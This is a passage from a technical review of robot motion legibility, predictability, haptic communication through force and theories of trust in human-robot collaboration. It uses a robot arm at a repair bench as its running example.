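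In the predictability test, people drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated how well it matched from 1 to 7. The predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average than the legible one. In the legibility test, a different group stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A score that rewarded early correct answers averaged 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in the answers.

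HERB was the exception: people rated its legible path at least as predictable as the direct one. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected it to come in from the side, but because it was more careful than a person. A third expected it to move one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp from above, and a fifth expected it to brace itself against the other object.

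The second study tested the limit on exaggeration, using only the dot. It compared the predictable path with six legible ones, whose limits doubled from β = 10 to β = 320, and had usable answers from 297 people. Legibility rose until β reached 40, then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall. The distribution of answers showed that it didn't because, with the loosest limit, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end, and the measure missed any confusion in between.

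In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a path and then named the goal. They were more confident at β = 40 than at either extreme. At 320, they were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was going for neither goal. The experiment supports having a limit, but the value of 40 comes from one dot in one layout and is little help in setting the limit for an arm at a bench.

### Working with the robot instead of watching it

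It is easier to watch a robot on video than while doing a job. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so participants couldn't start until they knew which cup the robot was reaching for. Each participant worked with functional, predictable and legible motion, all of the same duration.

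The main measure was coordination time, from the start of the robot's motion until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right bin. When the cups stood close together, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. It was much longer with functional motion than with either. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

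Fifteen of the 18 participants finished the whole task faster with legible motion, but the average difference wasn't significant. Video recordings showed that some participants guessed the cup early, then slowed down to look back and check. Twelve participants preferred the legible robot. Participants' ratings of fluency and trust were also higher for legible motion than for predictable motion, but not significantly.

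Functional motion probably did worse here than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers generated several paths with a partly random planner and kept the least legible. Some participants read intentions into the motion, saying the robot was searching or had "tricked me". They complained less about safety than about not knowing which cup to prepare for, and they were willing to work while the arm was moving.

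Surprisingly, participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and the two ratings were closely correlated (0.91). Some called the legible motion direct or efficient, although it was less efficient than the predictable motion. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising, so that whichever motion made the job easier seemed to be the one they had expected. In a follow-up without a job to do, 16 people thought about the motion they expected before watching videos of both, and about 70% then chose the predictable one. A questionnaire after a shared task may therefore measure how easy the robot was to work with. To measure predictability, researchers should ask people what they expect before the robot moves.

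Legible motion may also help when a person is steering the robot. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports 27% less user effort in a physical study of shared control.

### Predicting the rest of a job

Workers often know a robot's goal but not the order in which it will carry out the steps. If the arm has five screws to remove, the worker may want to know which one will be last so they can steady that corner of the casing.

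Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable if someone who knows the overall goal can infer the remaining actions after seeing the first t. For a plan with actions a_1 to a_T, starting state S and goal G, its t-predictability is

P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a_1, …, a_t)

With t = 0 this is ordinary predictability, since the observer has to anticipate the whole plan from the goal. To compute it, Fisac and colleagues assume that people expect efficient plans, with a probability that falls exponentially with the effort required. Suppose three screws sit in a row, one unit apart, and effort is the distance the arm travels between them. If the arm starts with the left-hand screw, it travels 2 units if it takes the middle one next, or 3 if it takes the right-hand one next. The probability of the shorter order is e^−2/(e^−2 + e^−3), or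 73%. If the arm starts with the middle screw, either order takes 3 units, so the worker can only guess which screw comes next.

A legible path makes a fixed goal clear, whereas a t-predictable planner can also change the ending. It chooses the beginning and ending together so that people who see the beginning can predict the ending. In one of the paper's examples, the shortest route around five targets begins at target 5. Target 4 is then an obvious next stop, but the order of the other three is unclear. If the robot begins at target 1, the route is longer, but people can guess that it will continue 2, 3, 4, 5. For motion, the same reasoning favours the narrower of two passages because it leaves fewer ways to continue.

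In an online experiment, 200 people watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the rest. Each person saw three planners, which assumed that the observer would see zero, one or two targets. The model's probabilities correlated strongly with people's accuracy (0.87). People predicted best when the planner's assumption was correct, although after two targets the planner that assumed two was not significantly better than the one that assumed one. The researchers chose layouts where the planners differed and the expected gain was large, so the benefit is likely to be smaller on a job not chosen this way.

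People didn't always prefer the planner that helped them most. Those who saw the robot's first two targets didn't prefer the planner designed for two observed targets over the one designed for one. Some complained about its "weird starting points", because it chose less sensible first moves to make the later ones obvious. Fisac and colleagues suggest that a weighted mix of different values of t, the number of targets observed, would work better in practice.

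They then put 14 people in a room with a wheeled robot that shut down five targets in turn. Each participant used a phone to steer a toy robot, which had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before the wheeled robot did, to jam their alarms. Participants succeeded more often when the wheeled robot's first target revealed which ones would follow than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the more revealing robot. Because participants acted through the toy, the study doesn't cover people who share a workpiece with the robot.

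### Plans that make sense to the person

A worker can know what a robot will do next and still think it is the wrong thing to do. For example, if an arm returns its screwdriver to the rack after every screw, a worker can easily anticipate this by the third screw but still find it annoying. Explicability is how well the robot's whole plan matches what the person thinks the robot should do to reach a known goal.

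*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) introduced explicability with the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could lower the blinds, switch off the light or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs might take the least effort for a robot that can't easily move around, but nobody would expect it. The paper measured explicability as the share of actions to which an observer can attach a purpose. An observer can tell that a rover is collecting something when it drives to a crate and loads it, but if the rover just drives back and forth, each purposeless move lowers its score.

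They tested this with a robot arm that built towers from blocks. Some blocks took the robot more effort to lift because they were heavy, but they looked the same as the light ones, so the least-effort plan could seem roundabout. Thirteen people watched recordings of two plans for each of eight towers. They could see the purpose of 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans, and of 97.3% in plans that the robot had also optimised for explicability. They rated the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the others 9.65. In this case the robot did extra work only because the observers didn't know which blocks were heavy. Marking those blocks might have made the least-effort plan explicable.

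Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues object in *Explicability?* (2018) that a person can see the purpose of an action without having expected it. Other work mostly measures the distance between the robot's behavior and what the person expects. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) compares the robot's plan with the closest plan the person might expect, and fits the distance to scores that people gave. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) also uses such a distance, and brings legibility, explicability and predictability into one framework.

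Chakraborti and colleagues show that explicable plans can be unpredictable. If the arm could sensibly remove five screws in several orders, each order is explicable, but the worker can't tell which one is coming. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable when its first moves look odd but leave only one way to finish, as with the robot whose starting points annoyed people in Fisac and colleagues' experiment.

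Dragan and Srinivasa call motion predictable when it matches what the observer expects, which is close to what Chakraborti and colleagues call explicable. The difference hardly matters for a single reach, since people mostly expect a short path. In a longer job, people's ideas of the right way to do it can differ a lot, so it is worth asking separately whether the worker can anticipate the next step and whether they think it is the right one.

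### Whose expectations?

All of these scores depend on a cost that the designer assumes. Pagliarani and colleagues call this convenient but restrictive, because people rarely have an explicit cost in mind and can find a robot's motion surprising without imagining how it plans. The five answers about HERB show how wrong a reasonable guess can be. A planner with the wrong cost may exaggerate its motion in a direction that gives the observer no information, even as its score improves.

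In her thesis, Dragan proposes that the robot use a person's own demonstrations to learn what motion that person expects. When a motion has only a few dimensions, the robot can infer a cost function that explains the demonstrations. This becomes intractable for an arm with many joints, so her method instead adapts a recorded demonstration to each new situation.

Pagliarani and colleagues would add evidence from interventions. They estimate how probable each motion is from demonstrations, then multiply that by the probability that people would let it continue. Suppose demonstrations give two routes 60% and 40%, but people let the first continue half the time and the second 90% of the time. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, which become 45% and 55% when rescaled to sum to 100%, so the second route is now the more expected one. They acknowledge that such estimates depend on which people supplied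 the data and need checking against what others find predictable. A missing correction is also weak evidence at a workbench, because someone with both hands full may put up with a bad route.

The other approach is to change the person's expectations. Dragan calls this familiarisation, in which people watch the robot until they learn how it moves. Dragan and Srinivasa report that this helped with motion based on squared speed, but had severe limits when the cost function was less natural. Combining the two approaches seems best, because a worker can get used to small oddities in how an arm moves but probably not to a cost function that makes no sense to them.

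### What exaggeration costs

More legible motion is often less predictable, which matters when a person's hands are near the robot. A worker who already knows that the arm is reaching for the right-hand part gains nothing from a bowed path and has to keep clear of a wider area.

The limit β addresses part of this, but Dragan and Srinivasa say that how to choose its value is an open problem. They suggest basing it on how ambiguous the situation is, which the legibility score of the direct path can measure. The tea study supports this, since legible motion brought no benefit when the cups stood far apart. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues conclude that predictable motion is better when people work close to a robot and don't need to guess its goal. At the bench, the arm could go straight for any part the worker has asked for by name and exaggerate its motion only when it has chosen between neighbouring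 parts itself.

### When the person isn't looking

Legible motion works only if someone notices it, and most experiments have used people who were watching closely. Goyal and colleagues account for inattention by dividing the cost in the formula by a number λ. With λ = 2 in the example above, the probability of B at the midpoint falls from 0.61 to 0.55 on the straight path and from 0.70 to 0.60 on the bowed one. A distracted worker would then learn about as much from the bowed path as an attentive one learns from the straight path.

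They tested this in a hallway 2 metres wide, where people walked back and forth to put stickers on easels while a robot came the other way. In the first study, 45 people encountered five controllers. One made the robot's destination legible, three made it clear which side the robot would pass on, and one didn't signal. Two of the three that showed the passing side adapted it to the person's movement.

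The destination-based controller did worst, with a competence rating of 4.62 out of 9, compared with 5.75 for the best adaptive controller. People also changed speed more abruptly around it. This makes sense, because anyone meeting a robot head-on in a hallway already knows that it is going to the other end, but needs to know which side to take. A planner can thus produce legible motion that doesn't tell people what they need to know. At the bench, the worker might care less about which part the arm is reaching for than about whether it will pass in front of their wrist or behind it.

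In the second study, another 45 people did the same job while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered the two adaptive controllers and the one that didn't signal. Their ratings of the three no longer differed significantly, but their movements did. For each encounter, the researchers measured how long before the closest point the person and the robot were already on course to pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres.

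| Controller | Attentive people | Distracted people |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, rewards a clear passing direction ("social momentum") | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Adaptive, aims to one side of the hallway's end | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| No signalling | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |

Distracted people walked more slowly, which may be why all their times were longer. Signalling helped them about as much as it helped attentive people. They also changed speed less abruptly around the social-momentum robot than around the one that didn't signal.

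Distraction therefore seems to weaken people's impression of legible motion more than it weakens the motion's effect on their behaviour. Goyal and colleagues predicted that legible motion would help distracted people even more than attentive ones, but found no support for this. They also found no evidence that distraction reduced the benefit, but a comparison between two separate groups of 45 could have missed a moderate change. They chose the timing measure after the experiment, and the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, which gave people plenty of time to react.

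The researchers suggest that distracted walkers respond to motion at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intends. Someone in a hallway at least faces the robot as it approaches, but a worker looking down into a pump casing may not see an arm coming in from behind one shoulder at all.

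## Feeling a robot's expectations through contact

A worker with a hand on a robot's arm can feel it move without looking. If the two are carrying a casing and the arm's planned path goes left, a worker who steps right feels the arm pull left.

Even the fixed rule of impedance control gives the worker some information. Suppose the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre. When the worker holds the arm 5 cm to the right of its planned position, the arm pulls left with 10 newtons. Someone used to the arm could tell from the pull the direction of the planned path and roughly how far away it is. They couldn't tell whether the robot is about to change the path, because the spring is equally stiff whether or not a change is coming.

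Force also reveals the arm's plan only when the person departs from it. If the worker and the arm both go left, the worker feels almost nothing. The review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes the same limit for robots that infer what people want. A robot that relies only on force learns from the effort a person applies, so it may respond sluggishly or make the person work harder than necessary. A legible path can show the arm's goal before anyone pushes.

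### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology have built robots whose resistance also depends on how readily they revise their expectations. *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle* (Sawada, Ohata and Tani, 2023) builds on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains learn and perceive by minimising a quantity called free energy. Active inference extends this theory to action. When an agent's prediction doesn't match what it senses, it can revise the prediction or act to make what it senses match. If a worker holds the robot's arm away from its predicted position, the robot partly revises its prediction and partly pushes back towards it, and the worker feels the push as resistance.

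The formula for free energy is

F = D_KL[q(z|X) ‖ p(z)] − E_q[log p(X|z)]

Here X stands for the robot's observations, in this case its joint angles, and z is a set of latent variables, hidden numbers that summarise what is going on, such as which movement is under way. The prior, p(z), is the probability the robot gives each value of z before taking the observations into account, and q(z|X) is its revised probability afterwards. The likelihood, p(X|z), is how probable the observations would be for a given value of z, and E_q averages the logarithm of this likelihood over the values of z, weighted by q. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior, and is zero if they are the same.

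The divergence is called complexity and the average is called accuracy. A robot could explain every push perfectly by changing its estimate each time, but large changes increase complexity and therefore free energy. Fukushima and Tani (2026) note in *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* that free energy is never lower than the surprise at the observations. A robot that keeps its free energy low therefore keeps its surprise low too.

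Sawada and colleagues multiply complexity by a number w, the meta-prior, which sets how much weight the prior gets relative to the evidence. Suppose an arm expects to be at 0 cm but a worker is holding it at 10 cm. If all the probabilities are bell curves of the same fixed width, the robot's estimate m is the value that minimises (10 − m)² + w·m². With w = 0.1, the estimate is 9.1 cm, close to the arm's actual position. With w = 1 it is 5 cm, and with w = 10 it is 0.9 cm, which leaves a gap of 9.1 cm between the estimate and the actual position. The robot acts to close that gap, so the worker has to push harder when w is high.

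### From prediction to force

Sawada and colleagues tested this on Torobo, a humanoid robot whose arms people can move by hand. They controlled the shoulder and elbow of both arms with a recurrent neural network, which feeds its state at each step into the next. The network learned four repeating movements, A to D, from sequences in which the odds of moving from one to another were fixed. After a cycle of A, the next cycle was A again 90% of the time, B 3% of the time and C 7% of the time. B, C and D also usually repeated, but when the movement changed, B and C led only to D, and D only to A.

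During contact, the network's weights stayed fixed. At each step, the network revised its estimate of the latent variables to fit a window of recent joint angles, then predicted the next angles. The controller combined this prediction with the person's push:

θ*_{t+1} = θ_t + k_r(θ̄_t − θ_t) + k_p ẽ_t

In this equation, θ_t is a joint's current angle and θ̄_t is the angle the network predicts for the next step, so the difference between them is the robot's intended step. The person's push is ẽ_t. To estimate it, the controller measures the torque at the joint and subtracts the torque that the robot's own motion should require, then ignores small values and smooths the rest. The gains k_r and k_p weight the intended step and the push, and θ*_{t+1} is the target angle for the motors.

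Suppose the robot intends to move a joint by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and the person pushes the other way. With illustrative gains of 1 on the step and 0.02 on the torque, a push of 5 units cancels the step and the joint stays still. A push of 8 units moves the target 0.06 radians in the person's direction. If the network then revises its prediction so that the intended step shrinks to 0.04 radians, any push above 2 units moves the target in the person's direction.

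The meta-prior doesn't appear in the control equation. It affects the force indirectly, because a network with a high w keeps its prediction for longer and the intended step stays large. The person therefore feels the gap between the planned motion and the arm's present position. They have to infer the goal from that gap, and they can't tell from the force whether the robot is likely to succeed.

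### How much force it took

An experimenter held both of Torobo's arms and tried to switch it from one movement to another, with w set to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The network had learned all of these switches, but they still took some force because each movement was much more likely to repeat than to change. Typically the torque rose first, then the prediction error and complexity, and finally the network's prediction changed to the new movement.

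On average, the experimenter needed significantly more torque at higher values of w. The prediction error was also larger, while the divergence from the prior was smaller, as the formula implies. When w was below 0.01, the robot's behaviour became noisy. When w was above 0.1, the experimenter had trouble starting a switch, and in preliminary trials ended up following the robot.

The researchers then kept w at 0.01 and compared learned switches with ones that never occurred in training, such as from A straight to D. The unfamiliar switches took more force, and only 24 of 30 attempts succeeded. A person could therefore feel resistance either because the robot gives its prior a lot of weight or because the requested movement is unfamiliar. The comparison grouped all the learned switches together, whether their probability was 3% or 15%, so it doesn't show how closely force tracks probability.

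The study shows that w changes how the robot responds, but provides little evidence about communication. The experimenter was the only partner and followed a list of switches decided in advance. The torque also depends on how hard the person pushes, and someone who expects a stiff robot may push harder from the start. Nobody tested whether a newcomer could tell from the force what the robot expected. Sawada and colleagues call for experiments with enough outside participants to study the human side.

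### A robot that changes its own resistance

In the 2023 experiments, the researchers set w by hand. In *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026), Oyama, Sawada and Tani let Torobo switch w between a high and a low value during contact. After revising its estimates, the robot averages the remaining error over the last 100 steps. When w is high, the robot's chance of switching to the low value at each step is 12% if this average is 0.03, 50% if it is 0.04 and 88% if it is 0.05. Once the error is low enough, the robot tends to switch back to the high value.

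When the experimenter guided the arms through one familiar movement, the average torque was 6.86 newton metres at high w and 3.57 at low w. In movement without a set pattern, it was 13.14 at high w and 10.89 at low w. The arm would presumably feel stiff to the person at first and then give way. Timing may explain part of the drop, because the robot tended to be at high w when a conflict began and at low w after it had started to adapt. The researchers didn't compare the switching robot with one whose w stayed fixed. They caution that their torque figure comes from the robot's control signals and doesn't measure human force.

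Another problem appeared in their freer task, where the network could fit the person's recent motion well but still mispredict what came next. An arm that has stopped resisting may therefore still be wrong about where the worker's hand will go next, even though it has adjusted to the hand's recent motion.

Other recent work from the group changes what the robot has learned. In Fukushima and Tani's experiment, a tutor applied less torque over successive teaching sessions as the robot learned to fetch an object. In *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Sawada and Tani, 2026), a robot learned new movements while someone guided it.

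None of this fills the gap left by the 2023 study. The partner in Oyama and colleagues' experiments was one of the authors, and Fukushima and Tani's human tutor was one of the experimenters. *Shall We Dance?* (Hashimoto, Tani and Kasahara, 2026) describes a demonstration closer to ordinary use, in which visitors are invited to dance hand in hand with a robot. When a visitor changes the movement, they feel resistance that fades as the robot adjusts. The robot can also match a change of tempo, and it doesn't need to have learned which movement usually follows which. But the paper reports no data on what visitors felt or understood.

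Studies with outside participants have tested related questions. In the physical study of *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 15 people used a game controller to steer a robot arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart, so they could see the robot's belief in its motion but not feel it. In *H2-COMPACT* (2025), a person and a humanoid carried a box together, but the robot had to infer the route from the force the person applied.

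### Moving without changing its mind

A robot arm can move easily under a person's hand and still keep its own goal. *Cognitive and motor compliance in intentional human-robot interaction* (Chame and Tani, 2019) defines motor compliance as the capacity to be moved by an outside force, and cognitive compliance as the capacity to change an internal prediction in response to evidence. At the repair bench, an arm with only motor compliance would let the worker guide it to the left-hand part, then return to the right-hand one as soon as the worker let go. If it had only cognitive compliance, it would hardly move under the push but would change its target.

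Their version of Torobo handled each joint separately. A joint gave way when the outside torque passed a threshold, and otherwise followed the network's prediction, so the person could push some joints while feeling the robot's intention through others. The researchers trained a rigid, a moderate and a flexible network, with w set to 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. One person then tried to switch the robot from each of three movements to each of the others, in 54 trials.

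A separate classifier estimated how well the robot's posture and its network's intention matched the movement the person wanted. In the first round with the rigid network, the posture matched with a probability of 0.37 but the intention with 0.12, so the person was moving the arms without changing the intention much. With the moderate network, the figures were 0.59 and 0.56.

Measuring the forces would not have revealed this difference, because the average outside torque across all trials was 1.8 newton metres for the rigid and moderate networks and 2.0 for the flexible one. Chame and Tani suggest that the person used their effort to force the arms into a new posture with the rigid network, and to keep an erratic robot on course with the flexible one.

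This seems to conflict with the later finding that a higher w requires more force, but the two studies varied w at different stages. Chame and Tani varied it during training and used the same very low value for every robot during contact, while Sawada and colleagues varied it during contact. Their controllers also differed. The relation between w and force therefore probably depends on the whole system, so someone who has learned to read one robot's resistance may misread another's.

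### How people read each other's force

The best evidence that people can infer a goal from force comes from experiments that did not involve robots' expectations. In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics*, Takagi, Usai and colleagues (2018) asked 14 pairs of people to follow a randomly moving target on a screen by bending their wrists. A curtain separated the partners, they weren't allowed to talk, and each saw only the target and their own cursor. In some trials, a pair of motorised devices linked their wrists with a virtual spring.

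The less accurate partner improved most with the stiffest spring. The better partner did no worse, but used more muscular effort. The results fitted a model in which each person uses the force to estimate the partner's target and combines this with what they see. A simulation in which the weaker partner simply followed the stronger one predicted instead that both would get worse. A softer spring makes the estimate of the partner's target noisier. To measure that effect, the researchers had eight more people follow a target they could feel through the spring but not see. Their errors were larger when the spring was softer.

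A robot that gives way easily is less tiring to redirect and easier to overrule than a stiffer one, but its partner may get a poorer sense of where it is heading.

Useful forces can be small. In *Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals*, Sawers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2017) had blindfolded pairs step forwards and backwards while holding force sensors between their hands. Only the leader knew the sequence, and both partners wore earphones. All the pairs managed the task to some extent, with forces of about 10 to 30 newtons. During unpredictable steps, pairs of expert dancers reached an average peak of 15.8 newtons, compared with 6.5 for pairs of novices. The forces also differed between phases of the movement, which suggests, but does not prove, that the follower learned from them what to do. In *Low-force human–human hand interactions induce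 gait changes through sensorimotor engagement*, light hand contact changed how people walked even though the forces were too small to push them into it, which supports this reading.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to a robot. People have a lifetime's experience of how human arms move, but they disagreed widely about how the robot HERB would reach for an object. Both partners in the wrist experiment were also following the same target, so each could use the other's force to improve their own estimate. A worker and a robot arm may be heading for different parts, and the worker then has to notice the mismatch and work out what it is.

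In *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements*, Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017) built a robot partner based on their model of how people estimate each other's goals. People improved with it much as they did with a human partner. This shows that a robot can take part in this kind of exchange when it behaves like a person doing the same task, but not that people can read a robot whose expectations differ from theirs.

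### When stiffness has another cause

Suppose the worker at the bench guides the arm by hand towards the left-hand part, and the arm resists. This may be because the network strongly expects to go right, or because the joint is worn or the arm has caught on a cable.

A faulty torque sensor can produce exactly the same resistance as a real expectation. In the earlier example, the worker needed more than 5 units of force to overcome an intended step of 0.1 radians. If the sensor falsely registers an extra 3 units in the robot's direction, the worker needs more than 8, which is also what a robot with a working sensor would require if it intended a step of 0.16 radians. The worker cannot tell the two cases apart by touch at that moment.

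The worker could learn more by continuing to push for a few seconds, then pushing in the opposite direction. With a controller like Torobo's, the likely results are as follows.

| Cause of the resistance | If the worker keeps pushing | If the worker pushes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation, low w | Fades as the network revises its prediction | The arm moves along with the push |
| Expectation, high w | Lasts | The arm moves along with the push |
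| Worn, stiff joint | Lasts | The arm resists this way too |
| Cable or other obstacle | Lasts | The arm moves freely |
| Torque sensor with a constant error | Lasts | The arm moves along with the push |

These tests identify a worn joint or a weakly held expectation fairly well, but they don't distinguish a strongly held expectation from a sensor error. In practice, it may also be hard to feel the difference between an arm that moves freely and one that helps. Pushing harder to find out is a bad idea if the arm has caught on something or is holding a powered screwdriver.

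Even when the resistance comes from an expectation, it isn't a reliable sign of confidence. In the 2023 experiments, a higher w during contact made the robot harder to redirect but gave it no better evidence. An arm with a high w would resist just as firmly when its estimate of the worker's goal was wrong as when it was right. The force would reflect the chance that the estimate was right only if the designer tied w to a tested estimate of that chance.

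A robot that adjusts w by itself can mislead in the opposite way. If a joint sensor fails, the network's predictions keep differing from the false readings, and a controller like Oyama and colleagues' may lower w. The arm then becomes easier to push, and the worker may think the robot has understood when it is giving more weight to a broken sensor. The researchers suggest adding an estimate of sensor reliability, so that the robot can rely on its learned movements when a sensor fails. But that would make the arm stiffer, and the worker would still need another way to find out why.

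## Trust and the part predictability plays in it

A worker who can anticipate a robot arm's movements, from the path it takes or the force it applies, will probably find it easier to work with, but won't necessarily trust it more. An arm can be easy to anticipate because it always makes the same mistake. Some theories treat predictability as one of many factors in trust, while one treats it as almost the only factor. The experiments so far fit the first view better.

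### What trust rests on

In an early account of trust, based on research on couples, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) described it as growing in stages. First, each partner learns to predict what the other will do. Dependability comes next, once the other's behaviour has been consistent for long enough to count on. The last stage is faith, which extends to situations the couple hasn't faced yet.

Muir's work on machines uses the same ideas. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) gave Muir's questionnaire to people working with a table-clearing robot. They rated how far they could predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trusted it overall. At the repair bench, a new worker might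 learn within days that the arm always comes in from the left. After a month in which it damages no screws, they count on it, and faith lets them give it a pump model it has never handled.

The comparison with couples is limited, because faith in a partner depends partly on beliefs about the partner's motives, and Chen and colleagues point out that automation has no intentions. They therefore assume that trust in a robot depends mainly on how capable it seems to people.

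Lee and See describe trust as an attitude towards a machine. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if nothing gets in the way. In their account, a worker's belief that they know what a robot arm will do next is only one of the beliefs behind trust, alongside beliefs about how the arm works and what it is for.

Sheridan (2019) breaks trust down further in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, with seven attributes that researchers could in principle measure.

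| Attribute | At the repair bench |
|---|---|
| Statistical reliability | The arm removes 95 of 100 screws without damage |
| Usefulness | It takes the heavy casing, which is the job the worker most needs help with |
| Robustness | It copes when a pump lies at an unusual angle |
| Understandability | The worker can see why it backed off a screw |
| Explication of intent | It shows which part it will fetch next |
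| Familiarity | The worker has used it for a year |
| Dependence | The worker has no other way to lift the casing |

The last two describe the user and the rest describe the machine. Predictability isn't listed separately, but Sheridan links it to understandability, because people who understand how a machine works can anticipate what it will do. With explication of intent, a robot announces its next move, which makes it predictable even to someone who doesn't know how it works.

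Sheridan argues that the importance of each attribute of trust depends entirely on what the machine is used for. For a mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor, reliability matters and almost nothing else does. The owner of a coffee maker may return it because they can't work out how to use it. The paper is conceptual and has no data. Dependence is an odd item on its list of attributes, because a worker who can't lift a casing alone depends on the robot arm whether they trust it or not.

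### Trust as extended control

Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) give predictability a much larger part in trust. In *Trust as Extended Control*, they apply active inference, the theory behind the robot Torobo's resistance, to the person. They start from the premise that people, too, act to reduce surprise. An obvious objection is that people often seek surprises. Schoeller and colleagues reply that exploring makes the world less surprising later. They suggest that this may explain why curiosity is an important source of accidents among robot operators, who want to find out what the machine does. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the premise hard to test, because seeking surprise and avoiding it would both support it.

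The next premise is that people feel in control when the result they sense matches the one they predicted. They don't feel in control when someone else lifts their arm, because they feel a movement they didn't predict, or when they try to lift an anaesthetised arm, because they predict a movement they don't feel. One of the brain's electrical responses, about a tenth of a second after an event, is weaker if the person caused or predicted the event, which supports the premise. But prediction alone can't be enough for a sense of control, since a worker may know to the second when the robot arm will return its screwdriver without feeling that they are making it do so.

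Schoeller and colleagues then argue that the actions of a tool or partner can become part of these predictions. An experienced crane operator can come to predict the swing of the load much as they predict the movement of their own hand. The paper relates this to empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent could send into the world through its actions and get back through its senses. Delay lowers empowerment. Hand guidance at the bench fits this premise well, because the worker pushes and feels the arm move at once. Fetching fits less well, because the arm picks its own path and sometimes its own target, so the worker's request determines only part of what happens. The premise seems strongest for robots that behave like tools, and Schoeller and colleagues accept that more autonomous robots will bring new requirements for trust.

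In one theory, trust is confidence about how a partner will respond, measured as precision, which is one divided by the variance. If a robot arm presents parts with a standard deviation of 1 cm around the place where a worker expects them, the precision is 1 per square centimetre. With a standard deviation of 5 cm, it is 0.04 per square centimetre. High precision lets people plan further ahead. If the worker can predict each of the arm's responses with 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance of being right about five in a row is 77%. At 70% per response, the chance falls to 17%, and there is little point in planning past the next step or two. This is a good explanation of why an erratic partner is tiring to work with and why people go back to doing the job by hand.

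It isn't clear which kind of confidence counts as trust, though. A worker may be sure that the arm will fetch the left part when asked, but not know whether a pause means that it is taking a second look or has crashed. They are then confident about the result of their request but not about what the arm's behaviour means. They could also be unsure which course of action is best. Schoeller and colleagues suggest fitting models to people's choices to estimate each kind of confidence separately, then checking which one correlates with established measures of trust. They don't report such an experiment, and until someone runs one, the theory is compatible with almost any relation between predictability and trust.

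The paper also proposes boredom as a sign of over-reliance. In its account of how trust develops, people progress from trial and error to faith, which it equates with relying on the machine too much. Boredom would be a convenient warning because a robot could perhaps detect it without asking any questions, but it only shows that the robot has stopped surprising the person. Whether someone relies on a robot too much depends on how well the robot works, and boredom doesn't show that. An arm that fetches the right part 999 times in 1,000 may bore the worker, and relying on it is still sensible.

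### The predictable machine that does harm

A worker can be almost certain how a robot arm will respond and still not trust it at all. If the arm swings back after every screw and hits the worker on the wrist, by the second day the worker knows exactly when the blow will come and how hard it will be.

Schoeller and colleagues can explain why a person wouldn't trust a robot that predictably injures people. At one point they describe trust as confidence that something will behave in beneficial ways. In active inference, moreover, the states that a living thing "expects" include the ones it needs to survive, so an injury is surprising in the technical sense even if the person sees it coming. The theory then holds, but "surprise" covers harmful events as well as unlikely ones, so predictability in the everyday sense is not enough for trust.

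Other accounts of trust address the case more directly. Lee and See's definition requires that the agent help the person achieve their goals, which this arm doesn't do. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues treat trust as a set of expectations. People may expect an agent to be reliable, competent, sincere or ethical. The worker at the bench predicts the arm accurately, but expects it to cause harm.

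People can also trust a partner whose movements they can't predict well. Patients trust surgeons when they can predict the outcome but not the next cut, and a worker might likewise trust a robot arm to remove five screws without knowing the order. Schoeller and colleagues can allow for this because they distinguish confidence about a partner's goals from confidence about its movements. A person in contact with a robot usually needs some of both. Someone with their fingers on the casing may trust the arm to remove the screws but still needs to know where the screwdriver is going next.

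### Equally reliable, unequally predictable

Suppose two robots each fail on 4 of 20 screws, so both are 80% reliable. One is consistent and fails only on the four rusty screws, while the other is erratic and fails at random.

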